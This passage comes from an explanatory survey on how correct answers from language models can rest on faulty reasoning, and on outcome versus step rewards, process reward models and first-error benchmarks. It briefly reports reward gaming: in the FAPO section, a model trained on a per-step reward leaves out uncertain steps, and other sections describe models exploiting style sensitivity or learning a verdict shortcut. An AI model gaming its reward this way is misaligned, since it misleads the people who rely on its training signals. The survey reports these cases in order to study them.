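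One in three is far above chance, since a random guess from 0 to 22 is right about 4% of the time. Of the 750 invalid traces that reached right answers at 23 operations, 384 (51.2%) passed every syntactic and arithmetic check. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong inputs. In 234 cases the faulty step still had the right value, as in the wrong-input trace of the manatee problem. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error.

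Both coincidences are common in arithmetic modulo 23 because it has only 23 possible values, so the 31.6% probably overstates what would happen with ordinary numbers. That figure also includes 352 traces that the program could not parse. The 384 traces that failed only the comparison with the problem make up 16% of the right answers. The decline looks reliable, because two training runs differed by about ten percentage points in answer accuracy at 23 operations, yet 68% of right answers had a valid trace in both. Training for twice as long raised that share only to 71%.

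### Traces that help without being valid

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately wrong traces. One model learned from problems paired with the traces of unrelated problems. None of its traces passed the checks, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range.

That 82% comes mostly from short problems. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15. Always answering 0 would score about 15% on the 15-operation problems. A model trained to answer without any trace did slightly better, with 88% overall and 25% at 15 operations. The swapped traces did not visibly improve accuracy, so the model must have solved the short problems without them.

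Shuffled traces did help. The researchers scrambled the words and numbers in the first sentences of each training trace into one unreadable block and left the remaining sentences intact. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, the model matched the normally trained one even on problems with 23 operations (60.1% against 58.0%). With 30% scrambled, it still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model trained without traces. No trace from either model passed the checks, as expected given the scrambled block, but the names and values were still in the text, and the models could evidently use them. With 75% scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations fell below 1%.

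A trace can also look better planned than it is. The normally trained model almost never computed a quantity the question didn't need, which earlier research had taken as a sign of planning. But the questions in its training problems always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the researchers asked for a different quantity, the share of right answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems with 20 operations. An unnecessary step would be, for example, counting the organs in the marsh when the question asks only for a manatee's salivary glands.

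Puduppully and colleagues keep their conclusion narrow. A model that writes an invalid trace may still have done sound computation internally, and their experiments do not measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer. They also warn against applying the percentages directly to frontier models, which are much larger and learn from different data.

### What outcome rewards do with flawed positives

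*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for flawed positives, or correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, in ordinary mathematics problems. No program can check the steps in such problems, so a language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the reasoning. It found flaws behind 20% to 40% of the correct answers from the three models examined, which had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Typical flaws were guessing the answer and skipping part of the derivation. As in iGSM, flawed positives were most common on problems that a model seldom solved.

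When researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives (correct answers reached by faulty steps) stayed near 30%.

Treating flawed positives as failures slowed progress at first but led to better accuracy in the end. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the changing mix of attempts. Early in training, the model rarely solves a problem soundly, and it can still learn something about reaching the answer from flawed positives. Once it can produce sound solutions, rewarding flawed positives reinforces flawed reasoning it no longer needs.

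Their method therefore gives a sound success a reward of 1, a flawed success 0 and a wrong answer −1, then scores each attempt against its group as described earlier. In an invented group of eight attempts with one sound success, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5 and each flawed success scores +0.71, so training encourages it. If the group later contains five sound successes, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the average is +0.5 and each flawed success scores −0.71, so training discourages it. The sign changes when sound successes outnumber wrong answers, so nobody has to schedule the switch.

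This requires a detector fast enough to run during training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model using error locations labelled by Qwen3-32B. They rewarded it for correct verdicts, reducing the reward the further its predicted error was from the labelled one. On a test set of solutions with right answers, it found 91.4% of the flawed ones, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Before this training, the same model found 97.9%, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Overcritical judges flag trifles such as an unsimplified fraction, so a flaw rate measured with one would be too high.

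With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.9% to 42.4% and cut the share of flawed positives from 15.5% to 7.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, that share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. A faulty argument is much more likely to reach the right option out of a few than the right number, so correct answers to multiple-choice questions deserve particular suspicion. People who checked 20 correct answers per test found differences in the same direction, though the samples were too small to measure the size of those differences reliably.

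Ding and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward, the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model began leaving out the steps it was not confident about, which produced more of the gaps in reasoning that the reward was supposed to prevent.

Existing reward models may not distinguish well between correct answers reached by sound reasoning and those reached by luck. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write several solutions to each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. Human raters judged the steps with the help of arithmetic checkers and code execution. They then compared these judgments with the scores from an outcome reward and two process reward models. The scores tracked final correctness much more closely than the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as well as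 good solutions, and sound work with a wrong answer scored almost as badly as work that was wrong throughout.

This is true of the outcome reward by definition, so the informative result is that the PRMs behaved similarly. Wang and colleagues attribute the PRMs' behaviour to training data whose step labels depend on final answers. That can hardly be the whole reason, because one of the two PRMs was trained on PRM800K, in which people labelled the steps. Sensitivity to style may also contribute. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), a model trained against a PRM lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were reworded.

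### Frontier models

The rates above come from small or older models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection designed to be difficult for current models. Each model wrote one solution per question in numbered steps. Physicists checked 174 of the 237 solutions. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (which had itself written a third of the solutions), checked all 237, and the lead author then settled the disagreements. Of the 154 right answers, 24 (15.6%) followed at least one false step.

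Most of these errors did not affect the answer. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that left the requested result unchanged. Only two solutions, 1.3% of the correct answers, lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. In one of them, the model had to say whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

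The flaw rate for these models is therefore 15.6%, 10.4% without the abandoned or repaired errors, or 1.3%, depending on which errors are counted. The first 22 errors mostly don't matter to a reader who needs only the answer, but they do matter to a student who learns from the derivation or an engineer who reuses an intermediate value. These rates are also uncertain, because the human and AI checks agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

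Knowing the right answer does not seem to help a judge find faulty steps in solutions that reach it. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to look for errors in solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. On solutions with wrong answers, the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On flawed positives, which reach the correct answer by faulty steps, the share fell from about 52% to 44%, a drop that could be due to chance. In a further test with seven of the models, they presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share of faulty solutions flagged was 66 points lower than when the models had the true reference answer, so these judges were largely checking the final answer. The detection prompt in *FAPO* also includes the correct answer, so its judges may have missed flaws for the same reason.

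### Answer scores and proof grades

Graders score a proof on its argument, so proofs are a useful test of whether models reason as well as they answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that guessing a short answer to an olympiad problem is often much easier than deriving it. For *Proof or Bluff* (2025), experts graded models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). No model scored above 30% and most scored below 5%, although leading models in early 2025 rivalled top human participants in competitions that grade only final answers. Later that year, *MathArena* (2025) found that the best models outperformed the top 1% of human participants across its competitions but scored below 40% on the proofs of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

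A year later the best scores were far higher. According to the website Enterprise DNA, the MathArena team's grading of the 2026 USAMO gave GPT-5.4 95%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. But a jury of three language models did this grading, and model graders can be lenient. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a comparison on university-level proofs, human experts gave 67.7%, while one model judge, Llama 4 Maverick, gave 90.2%. Leniency could hardly explain the whole rise from under 30% to 95%, but it makes the exact figure doubtful.

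*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compares answers and proofs on the same problems, which olympiad scores do not. Former olympiad competitors and finalists graded full solutions that reached the right answer to 112 problems from final-answer competitions. When a valid proof was also required, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. A right answer can therefore be much stronger evidence of a valid proof from one model than from another of the same period. Pairs of graders agreed on about 90% of the proofs they both judged, so some of the 8% drop may be grading error.

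In harder mathematics, there is still a large gap between answering questions correctly and proving general results. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) pairs research-level proof problems with smaller questions that have checkable answers. One problem asks for a formula that counts a certain type of graph for every genus (a whole number that classifies the graphs), while its subquestions ask only for the count at genus 3, 8 and 10,000. In the current version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 scores 75% on the subquestions and fully solves an estimated 49% of the main problems. The difference shows how much an answer score can overstate the ability to prove the general result, but it is not a rate of flawed positives, because a model can compute three counts correctly without finding the general formula.

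In June 2026, the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a test with previously unseen problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Such scores depend on how strict the graders are. At a Harvard session described in Scientific American, experts accepted AI proofs if the flaws were minor and easy to patch, which is the usual standard of mathematics journals. They judged some proofs borderline.

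On competition problems, the gap between how often the best models get the answer right and how often they write a correct proof has shrunk a great deal. The evidence that correct answers reached by faulty steps have become rarer is less direct, because the studies use different problems, graders and definitions. They also judge the solution a model presents, which may be tidier than the reasoning trace it wrote beforehand.

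### Wrong answers after mostly sound work

The opposite mismatch, good reasoning with a wrong answer, is easy to produce. In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a model that calculates correctly but then copies the wrong multiple-choice option or rounds badly in the last step. An outcome reward penalizes the whole solution, as it does the slip trace of the manatee problem.

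Answers marked wrong are sometimes correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. The checkers had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Answer keys contain errors too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer incorrect or physically unsound in 16 of them. If a trace looks sound throughout but its answer is marked wrong, it is worth checking the grader and the key before looking for a hidden flaw in the reasoning.

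Errors that a model later corrects fit neither category well. Yeadon and colleagues do not penalize a model for trying an approach and dropping it, but they count a false claim as an error even if the model later withdraws it. In their pilot study, annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. Ding and colleagues regard long self-correction as useful early in training but less desirable once the model can solve the problem directly, and their trained model did move towards shorter solutions. A repaired error is still useful for diagnosis because it marks a place where the model tends to go wrong and shows that the model can recover. Recording the first false step and its repair separately preserves both facts.

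## How much a final result reveals about an early step

One wrong answer does not show which step failed, but a developer can grade thousands of attempts and compare the pass rates of attempts that begin with different steps. A difference in pass rates gives some information about those steps. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) argues that the number of results needed to get this information grows exponentially with the distance between the step and the answer. A 2025 theorem states that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically about as easy as learning from step rewards. The two results seem to conflict but are compatible, mainly because finding a faulty step and learning to solve problems are different goals.

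### How the signal fades

Emadi uses one model for factory lines, customer journeys and reasoning traces. In this model, something goes through H stages, and only a final test shows whether it passes or fails. In a reasoning trace, each step is a stage, and the state after each step is the content of the partial solution, regardless of wording. The next state depends only on the current state and chance.

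Suppose a solution is on track after a good step t and off track after a bad one, and each later step has the same 5% chance of switching it to the other state. One step later, the probability of being on track is 95% if step t was good and 5% if it was bad. The gap has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 90, and each further step multiplies it by 0.9. It is 35 points after 10 steps and 1.5 points after 40. A solution that ends after those 40 steps passes 50.7% of the time if step t was good and 49.3% if it was bad, and telling these rates apart takes thousands of graded attempts.

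Emadi measures the difference between the two cases by their chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of such a gap. The contraction rate η is the largest share of this divergence that can survive a stage. It is 0.9² = 0.81 in the example, 1 if a stage blurs nothing and 0 if it erases everything. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Let Δ², the signal strength, be the divergence between the states that a good and a bad step t leave behind.
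2. After one more stage, at most ηΔ² remains, and after two, at most η²Δ². Since H − t stages follow step t, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² remains at the end.
3. The result depends only on the final state, so it cannot separate the two cases any better than that state does. Detecting a divergence of size x takes at least about 1/x results, so the number needed is at least about 1 ÷ (η^(H−t) × Δ²).

### The critical horizon

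Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, the farthest that n results can reach back from the answer:

H − t ≤ ln(n × Δ²) ÷ ln(1/η)

The full formula has a small correction for the error rate that the tester accepts. With 10,000 results and a signal strength of 0.2, the numerator is ln 2,000 = 7.60. Dividing by ln(1/0.85) = 0.163 gives 47 steps, and dividing by ln(1/0.90) = 0.105 gives 72, which match the values in Emadi's paper. The table extends the calculation to other rates and to a million results.

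| Contraction rate η | Horizon with 10,000 results | Horizon with 1,000,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21 steps | 34 steps |
| 0.85 | 47 steps | 75 steps |
| 0.90 | 72 steps | 116 steps |
| 0.99 | 756 steps | 1,214 steps |

The contraction rate matters much more than the amount of data. The last row describes a process in which each step goes wrong 1% of the time and nothing repairs an error. A bad step then always leads to a fail, and a good one leads to a pass unless a later step goes wrong. Even in a long trace, the signal fades quickly only if later steps often spoil a good start or repair a bad one.

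Emadi concludes that a 50-stage process needs an intermediate check at η = 0.85, but that final testing is enough at η = 0.90. Only the first conclusion follows, because the formula gives a necessary condition. It shows that final testing fails beyond the horizon, but not that it works within the horizon. In a simulation with η = 0.7, accuracy in telling good steps from bad ones fell to chance about 23 steps from the end, although the formula put the horizon at 26 steps.

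The model could explain a known problem in reinforcement learning. Networks trained on outcomes to predict success tend to give nearly the same prediction for every early step. According to Emadi, no better prediction is possible with so little information. But Emadi did not measure η in a language model. The simulations that match the decay formula used artificial chains with a known η, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that it fits real reasoning.

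### Parallel rollouts and intermediate checks

Sampling more rollouts for the same problem adds less information than their number suggests, because their results tend to agree. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, W rollouts are equivalent to only W ÷ (1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 10 rollouts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and 100 are equivalent to 4.8, and no number of rollouts is equivalent to more than 5. Even five times as much data extends the horizon by only 15 steps at η = 0.9. On GSM8K problems, Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 rollouts were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

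This limit applies when someone pools results from many problems, because attempts at the same problem tend to pass or fail together, depending on its difficulty. It does not apply to estimating the value of a single partial solution. If a program draws every continuation separately from the same text, 500 rollouts give 500 results that are independent given that text. However, more rollouts do not widen the gap between two step values. In the example with the 5% switches, detecting the 1.5-point difference would still take thousands of rollouts from each beginning.

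If someone checks the state after step u, the signal from step t has to pass through only u − t steps, rather than all the steps to the final result. If the contraction rate is the same throughout, the hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest unchecked stretch, so even spacing is best. In a 50-stage process with η = 0.85 and a signal strength of 0.2, a single check at the midpoint lowers the minimum number of samples from about 17,000 to about 290. Emadi also simulated three checks in a 20-step process. The worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing and 0.69 to 0.77 when the checks came early, late or at random.

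If the contraction rate varies, each check should come as late as the accumulated loss allows. In one of Emadi's examples, a customer journey with 50 stages, the early stages blur the signal much more than the later ones, and the best place for the single check is after stage 16. In a reasoning trace, the same rule would put checks close together where the model often changes course and far apart in routine calculation.

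### Ninety-nine good steps out of a hundred

The longer a trace is, the more it matters whether step scores are added or multiplied. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being correct, a trace has 99 correct steps on average, but the probability that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A reward that adds step scores is therefore close to its maximum for a model that makes at least one error in about 63% of its traces.

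Multiplying the step scores rewards only traces without errors, but a weak model learns little from such a reward. For a trace of H steps, each with accuracy p, the sum of the scores grows at a rate of H as p improves, and the product grows at a rate of H × p^(H−1). With 100 steps at 95% accuracy, the product's rate is 0.6% of the sum's. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the model improves.

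If every trace has the same length and every step has the same accuracy p, raising p improves both objectives, so they do not conflict. They conflict when a model can trade accuracy for length. For example, a sum that awards one point per correct step gives 19 points to a 20-step solution with one fatal error and only 10 to a flawless 10-step solution.

Emadi's evidence for this problem in real traces is limited. Out of 50 GSM8K solutions, 8 had a wrong answer even though an automatic checker rated at least 80% of their steps correct. In 6 of those 8, the checker rated every step correct because it tested only whether the numbers were consistent. Multiplying the step scores would not have helped with those six, which needed a better checker.

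### When outcomes are enough

The theorem from 2025 comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. In their setting, each step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each recorded attempt. The learner looks for a reward function whose step rewards add up to the observed totals as closely as possible, and then uses it in place of the missing step rewards. The theorem limits how far this function can misjudge the average reward of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing steps, such as a language model. Apart from a constant factor, the error is at most

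H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) ÷ n)

where n is the number of recorded attempts, M the number of candidate reward functions (which must include the true one) and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. The length H enters as a power and not as an exponent, which is what "up to polynomial factors" means.

The data-coverage assumption is that C is not too large. C is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there to how often the policy that produced the data does. Suppose there are 20 separate rounds, each with a choice between left and right. The data come from random choices, and the new policy always goes left. It makes each of its choices twice as often as the random policy, so C is 2, even though random choices produce a run of 20 lefts only about once in a million attempts. The proof shows that it is enough for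 outcome data to cover the individual choices, rather than complete sequences.

The proof relies on different beginnings leading to the same state. What follows that state does not depend on how the attempt reached it, so the data pair each beginning with many endings. If the fitted function misjudged some beginnings much more than others, the error would show up in the totals.

In a language model, the state is normally the whole text so far, so texts that begin differently never reach the same state. If the 20 choices were words in a text, C would be about a million, and the guarantee would require a correspondingly large amount of data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions reduces to coverage of whole sequences when each token counts as an action. Step rewards do not avoid this problem, because their standard guarantees depend on the same ratio. Even if learning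 from final results is no harder than learning from step rewards, both can therefore be equally impractical.

The theorem also does not directly apply to human correctness labels. In the theorem, step rewards add up to the outcome, but a trace with 99 correct steps and one fatal error has 99 positive labels and a wrong answer. The theorem therefore does not show that labels like those in PRM800K are redundant.

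Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to learners that collect their own data. With good coverage, their guarantee for learning from outcomes requires only about H times as many attempts as a standard guarantee for step rewards, where H is the number of steps. But they also showed that outcomes can require far more attempts than step rewards even when there are only two steps. In the problems they constructed, where the reward depends on d features, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² for step rewards and exponentially with d for outcomes.

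### Advantages as step rewards

Developers often turn outcomes into step rewards by estimating step values from rollouts. Jia and colleagues show that it matters which quantity is used as the reward. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Suppose the value, or chance of success, is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first step, 0.4 after the second, and 1 after the third, which gives the right answer. The advantages are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6, which sum to 0.5, the final result of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. Every attempt at a problem has the same starting value, so maximizing the total advantage also maximizes the result. This holds for values from any policy, even a weak one.

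Rewarding the values themselves can favor the wrong policy. In an invented example, two methods have two steps each. The first succeeds 70% of the time whatever the second step is, so its values add up to 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The second has a value of only 0.2 after its first step, because the current model usually continues badly, but the best second step always succeeds. Its values add up to at most 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the first method earns more reward even though it fails more often. Jia and colleagues prove that this mistake can lose at least a third of the maximum reward.

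A step's advantage is a sound training target but may not reveal a fault. In the manatee problem, the step that uses the wrong input hardly changes the chance of reaching 14, so its advantage is close to zero. Where the signal fades quickly, the advantages of early steps are also very small and hard to estimate.

### Learning a policy and locating a fault

Emadi states, but does not prove, that deep processes fall outside the theorem's conditions because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with length. One of Emadi's examples suggests otherwise. It has three states (on track, minor error and fatal error), and every state leads to every other with a probability of at least 10%. A model that generates data this way is in each state at least a tenth of the time, so no other model can be in any state more than ten times as often. If the data also cover the possible actions well, the theorem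 applies. Even so, η is at most 0.7, and a million results with a signal strength of 0.1 give useful information about steps only up to 32 steps back.

Both results can hold here because an early step that is hard to detect from the final result also has little effect on that result. If a good early step raises the pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points, a learner that cannot recognize it loses only 0.1 points. An engineer who wants to locate a fault still needs to know that the step was wrong, however little it affected the result. The theorem does not guarantee that the engineer can find this out, because it covers a policy's average reward and not the reward of each step. In every attempt, a fitted function could give step 3 a reward 0.3 too high and step 4 a reward 0.3 too low. The totals would be right, but an engineer relying on the step rewards would blame the wrong step.

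An early mistake can reduce the success rate more as the model gets better at the other steps. Suppose a 100-step trace has an error at step 3 and nothing repairs errors. If each of the other 99 steps is correct 95% of the time, fixing step 3 raises the success rate from zero to only 0.6%. If each is correct 99.9% of the time, the same fix raises it to about 91%.

### Traces that repair themselves

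Reasoning models often return to an earlier step and correct it. Emadi's model includes such repairs. In the three-state example, a solution with a fatal error has a 10% chance of being back on track one step later. Frequent repair lowers η and shortens the horizon because solutions that began badly end more like those that began well. This matters little to someone who only wants right answers, but a repaired error leaves no evidence in the final result, though the error and its correction may still be visible in the text.

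The assumption that the next state depends only on the current one fits real traces less well. At step 60, a model can reread the exact words of step 3, which a short summary of the current state may omit. Including all earlier text in the state would solve this, but then traces with different beginnings would never reach the same state, and the decay bound would no longer rule anything out.

Emadi also considers summaries that are only approximately sufficient. If each step adds an error of up to δ, the gap between the two pass rates can be larger by up to 2(H − t)δ, a penalty that Emadi calls typically negligible. For 50 steps and δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.1, while at η = 0.85 and a signal strength of 0.2, the decayed signal contributes only about 0.005. The true gap could therefore be ten percentage points, which a few hundred graded attempts would be enough to detect. The proof of an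 exponential barrier therefore fails under even a small departure from the model's assumptions.

The bound also counts only the information in the pass/fail results. A learner that reads the traces can identify which intermediate results tend to lead to success, then judge earlier steps by whether they produce those results. A language model can also recognize many errors before it sees any labels.

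In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to evaluate solutions it had not written. The model reasoned in writing, then labeled every step and judged the whole solution. Its reward depended only on the final verdict, but training reinforced the entire response, including any checking of steps that led to the right verdict.

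The training used only 3,200 solutions labeled right or wrong. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step or recognizing that there is none, the model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 with prompting alone. The improvement depended largely on written reasoning, since a related model gained 13.9 points with it but only 0.7 when it had to give its labels directly.

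Fan and colleagues prove that a model's written reasoning must contain information about the steps if the step labels determine the outcome and the model needs that reasoning to reach accurate verdicts. But a right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so the proof guarantees at most enough information to tell that some step is wrong, not which one. The model scored 60.3 before training, so much of its ability to locate errors probably came from what it already knew.

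A model can get better at judging whole solutions without getting better at labeling individual steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, kept improving at judging whole solutions during training, while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. On agent tasks, the same kind of training raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and all three models stayed below 50%. When an agent fails because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

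## Finding the first wrong step

The most direct way to locate an error is to judge each step and record the first wrong one. For the two faulty manatee traces, the records would be "step 4, wrong input" and "step 5, arithmetic slip". An evaluator splits the trace into steps, defines what counts as an error, labels the steps in order, and notes the position and type of the first error. The evaluator's choices at each of these stages can change the result.

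### From a trace to a record

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this task. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The models separated steps with blank lines, but some used so many that a step was only a fragment, and others so few that a step held several deductions. The researchers therefore removed all line breaks and had a language model insert new ones at logical boundaries, which changed the wording of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions.

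*Reasoning Jury* splits much longer traces with a simple rule instead of a model, because a model splits the text differently from run to run and may rewrite it. The rule is to split at a blank line only if a sentence ends just before it, which keeps most code and multi-line algebra in one piece.

Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a mathematical error, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a gap where the argument needs justification. The last criterion makes the definition strict because a step can fail it even if its conclusion is true. Two evaluators who agree on everything except gaps may record different first errors for the same trace.

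ProcessBench's annotators, like PRM800K's, stop at the first wrong step. ProcessBench counts steps from 0 and uses −1 for "no error", so it would label the wrong-input manatee trace 3, the slip trace 4 and the valid trace −1.

ProcessBench does not record the type of error, because Zheng and colleagues considered it impractical to sort errors into categories. A description of the error does help with diagnosis, though. The judges in *Reasoning Jury* describe each defect, list the steps where it occurs, rate its severity and quote the passage. In one test, a model retried 877 solutions to 2026 AIME problems after the judges had flagged those solutions. It got 71.2% right when it saw only the positions of the defects, and 76.2% when it also saw the descriptions and severity ratings.

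### Four ways to label a step

The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam, but they still hesitated so much over the harder problems that the researchers gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three never agreed. The benchmark therefore contains the clearer cases, and a score on it probably overstates how well a model would do on arbitrary traces. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. Human labeling is also slow. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test with 200 solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems, took more than 500 hours of human work, or over two and a half hours per solution.

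A language model used as a judge needs only a prompt, but its verdicts can be unstable. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had six models grade competition proofs repeatedly. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier models but up to about 25% less consistent across repeated judgements. The choice of prompt affected all six models' accuracy. A single verdict from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a particular step.

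The rollout method became popular through Math-Shepherd, a 2024 dataset and labelling procedure that needs an answer key but no human judgement of steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a version in which a model writes eight continuations from the end of each step. A "hard" label marks the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and a "soft" label is the fraction that do.

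Hard labels can mark sound steps as wrong and faulty steps as correct. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success after a sound step because the rest of the problem is difficult. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step is labeled "wrong". If a faulty step leaves the same 10% chance, because errors sometimes cancel or the model corrects itself, it is labeled "correct" 57% of the time.

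Programs can check some reasoning steps, as the iGSM checker does. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) similarly obtains step labels from planning problems. Ordinary prose has to be translated before a program can check it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), a language model splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make checkable claims, and links each to the earlier sentences it depends on. A search tool then compares factual claims with web sources. For logical claims, a language model writes the premises and conclusion as formulas, and the theorem prover Z3 checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

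The prover checks the formulas exactly, but they may not mean the same thing as the prose. Chen and colleagues also flag a claim as a factual error when the sources conflict or the search finds no sources. This catches more errors but also produces false alarms, which a person then has to identify.

### The Qwen comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared three of these labellers by training PRMs on their labels, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and on best-of-8, where each PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem from seven other test sets.

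ProcessBench measures how often a model identifies the exact position of the first error in faulty solutions and how often it reports no error in sound ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so it is low if either is low, and a model that accepted every solution would score 0. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on human labels located 53.1% of the first errors and accepted 95.3% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 68.2.

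| Source of step labels | Training samples | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | Olympiad-Bench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best-of-8 (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

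The judge and rollout labels in the second and third rows cover the same 860,000 solutions, so the 6.4-point difference comes from the labels. The comparison with human labels doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because PRM800K contains different solutions. Even so, the human labels gave the best result on olympiad problems with less than a third of the data, although they cover only problems from MATH.

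Rollout labels gave the best results on GSM8K but did much worse on the olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions located only 12.7% of the errors and rejected more than half of the sound solutions. This is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic above. On easy problems, a sound step nearly always leads to the right answer and a faulty one seldom does, but on hard problems the model may fail to reach it after either kind of step.

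### Why best-of-8 reversed the order

Best-of-8 ranked the three labellers in the opposite order, with rollouts first, the judge second and people last. The difference was only one percentage point across seven test sets, and all three PRMs did worse than majority voting, which got 66.2% right, so this does not show that rollout labels are better for choosing solutions. The more important result is that a 16-point lead in finding errors brought no benefit in best-of-8. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found the same lack of connection across seven PRMs in *PRMBench*, a second test of step judgements, where the rank correlation between benchmark and best-of-8 results was −0.05.

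One cause is that best-of-8 checks only the answer, and many right answers follow from faulty steps. Annotators found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer ProcessBench solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly gives such a solution a low score may pick one with a wrong answer instead, which best-of-8 counts as a failure. These percentages come from models released up to 2024 and depend on a strict definition of error, so they do not describe current models. Zhang and colleagues also had people check right-answer solutions from their best-of-8 generator, and the share with errors again rose with difficulty.

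A PRM is not penalized for missing such errors. ProcessBench contains 521 flawed positives, and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in only 3.8% of them, averaged over the four subsets, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. Some PRMs had in effect become outcome models. Four public PRMs gave their lowest step score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

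How the step scores are combined also matters. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them, as Lightman and colleagues had done. That makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. But a PRM trained on rollouts predicts the chance of eventual success, and each prediction already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. Using only the last step's score worked much better than multiplying for these PRMs, but worse for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

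### Keeping only the labels that agree

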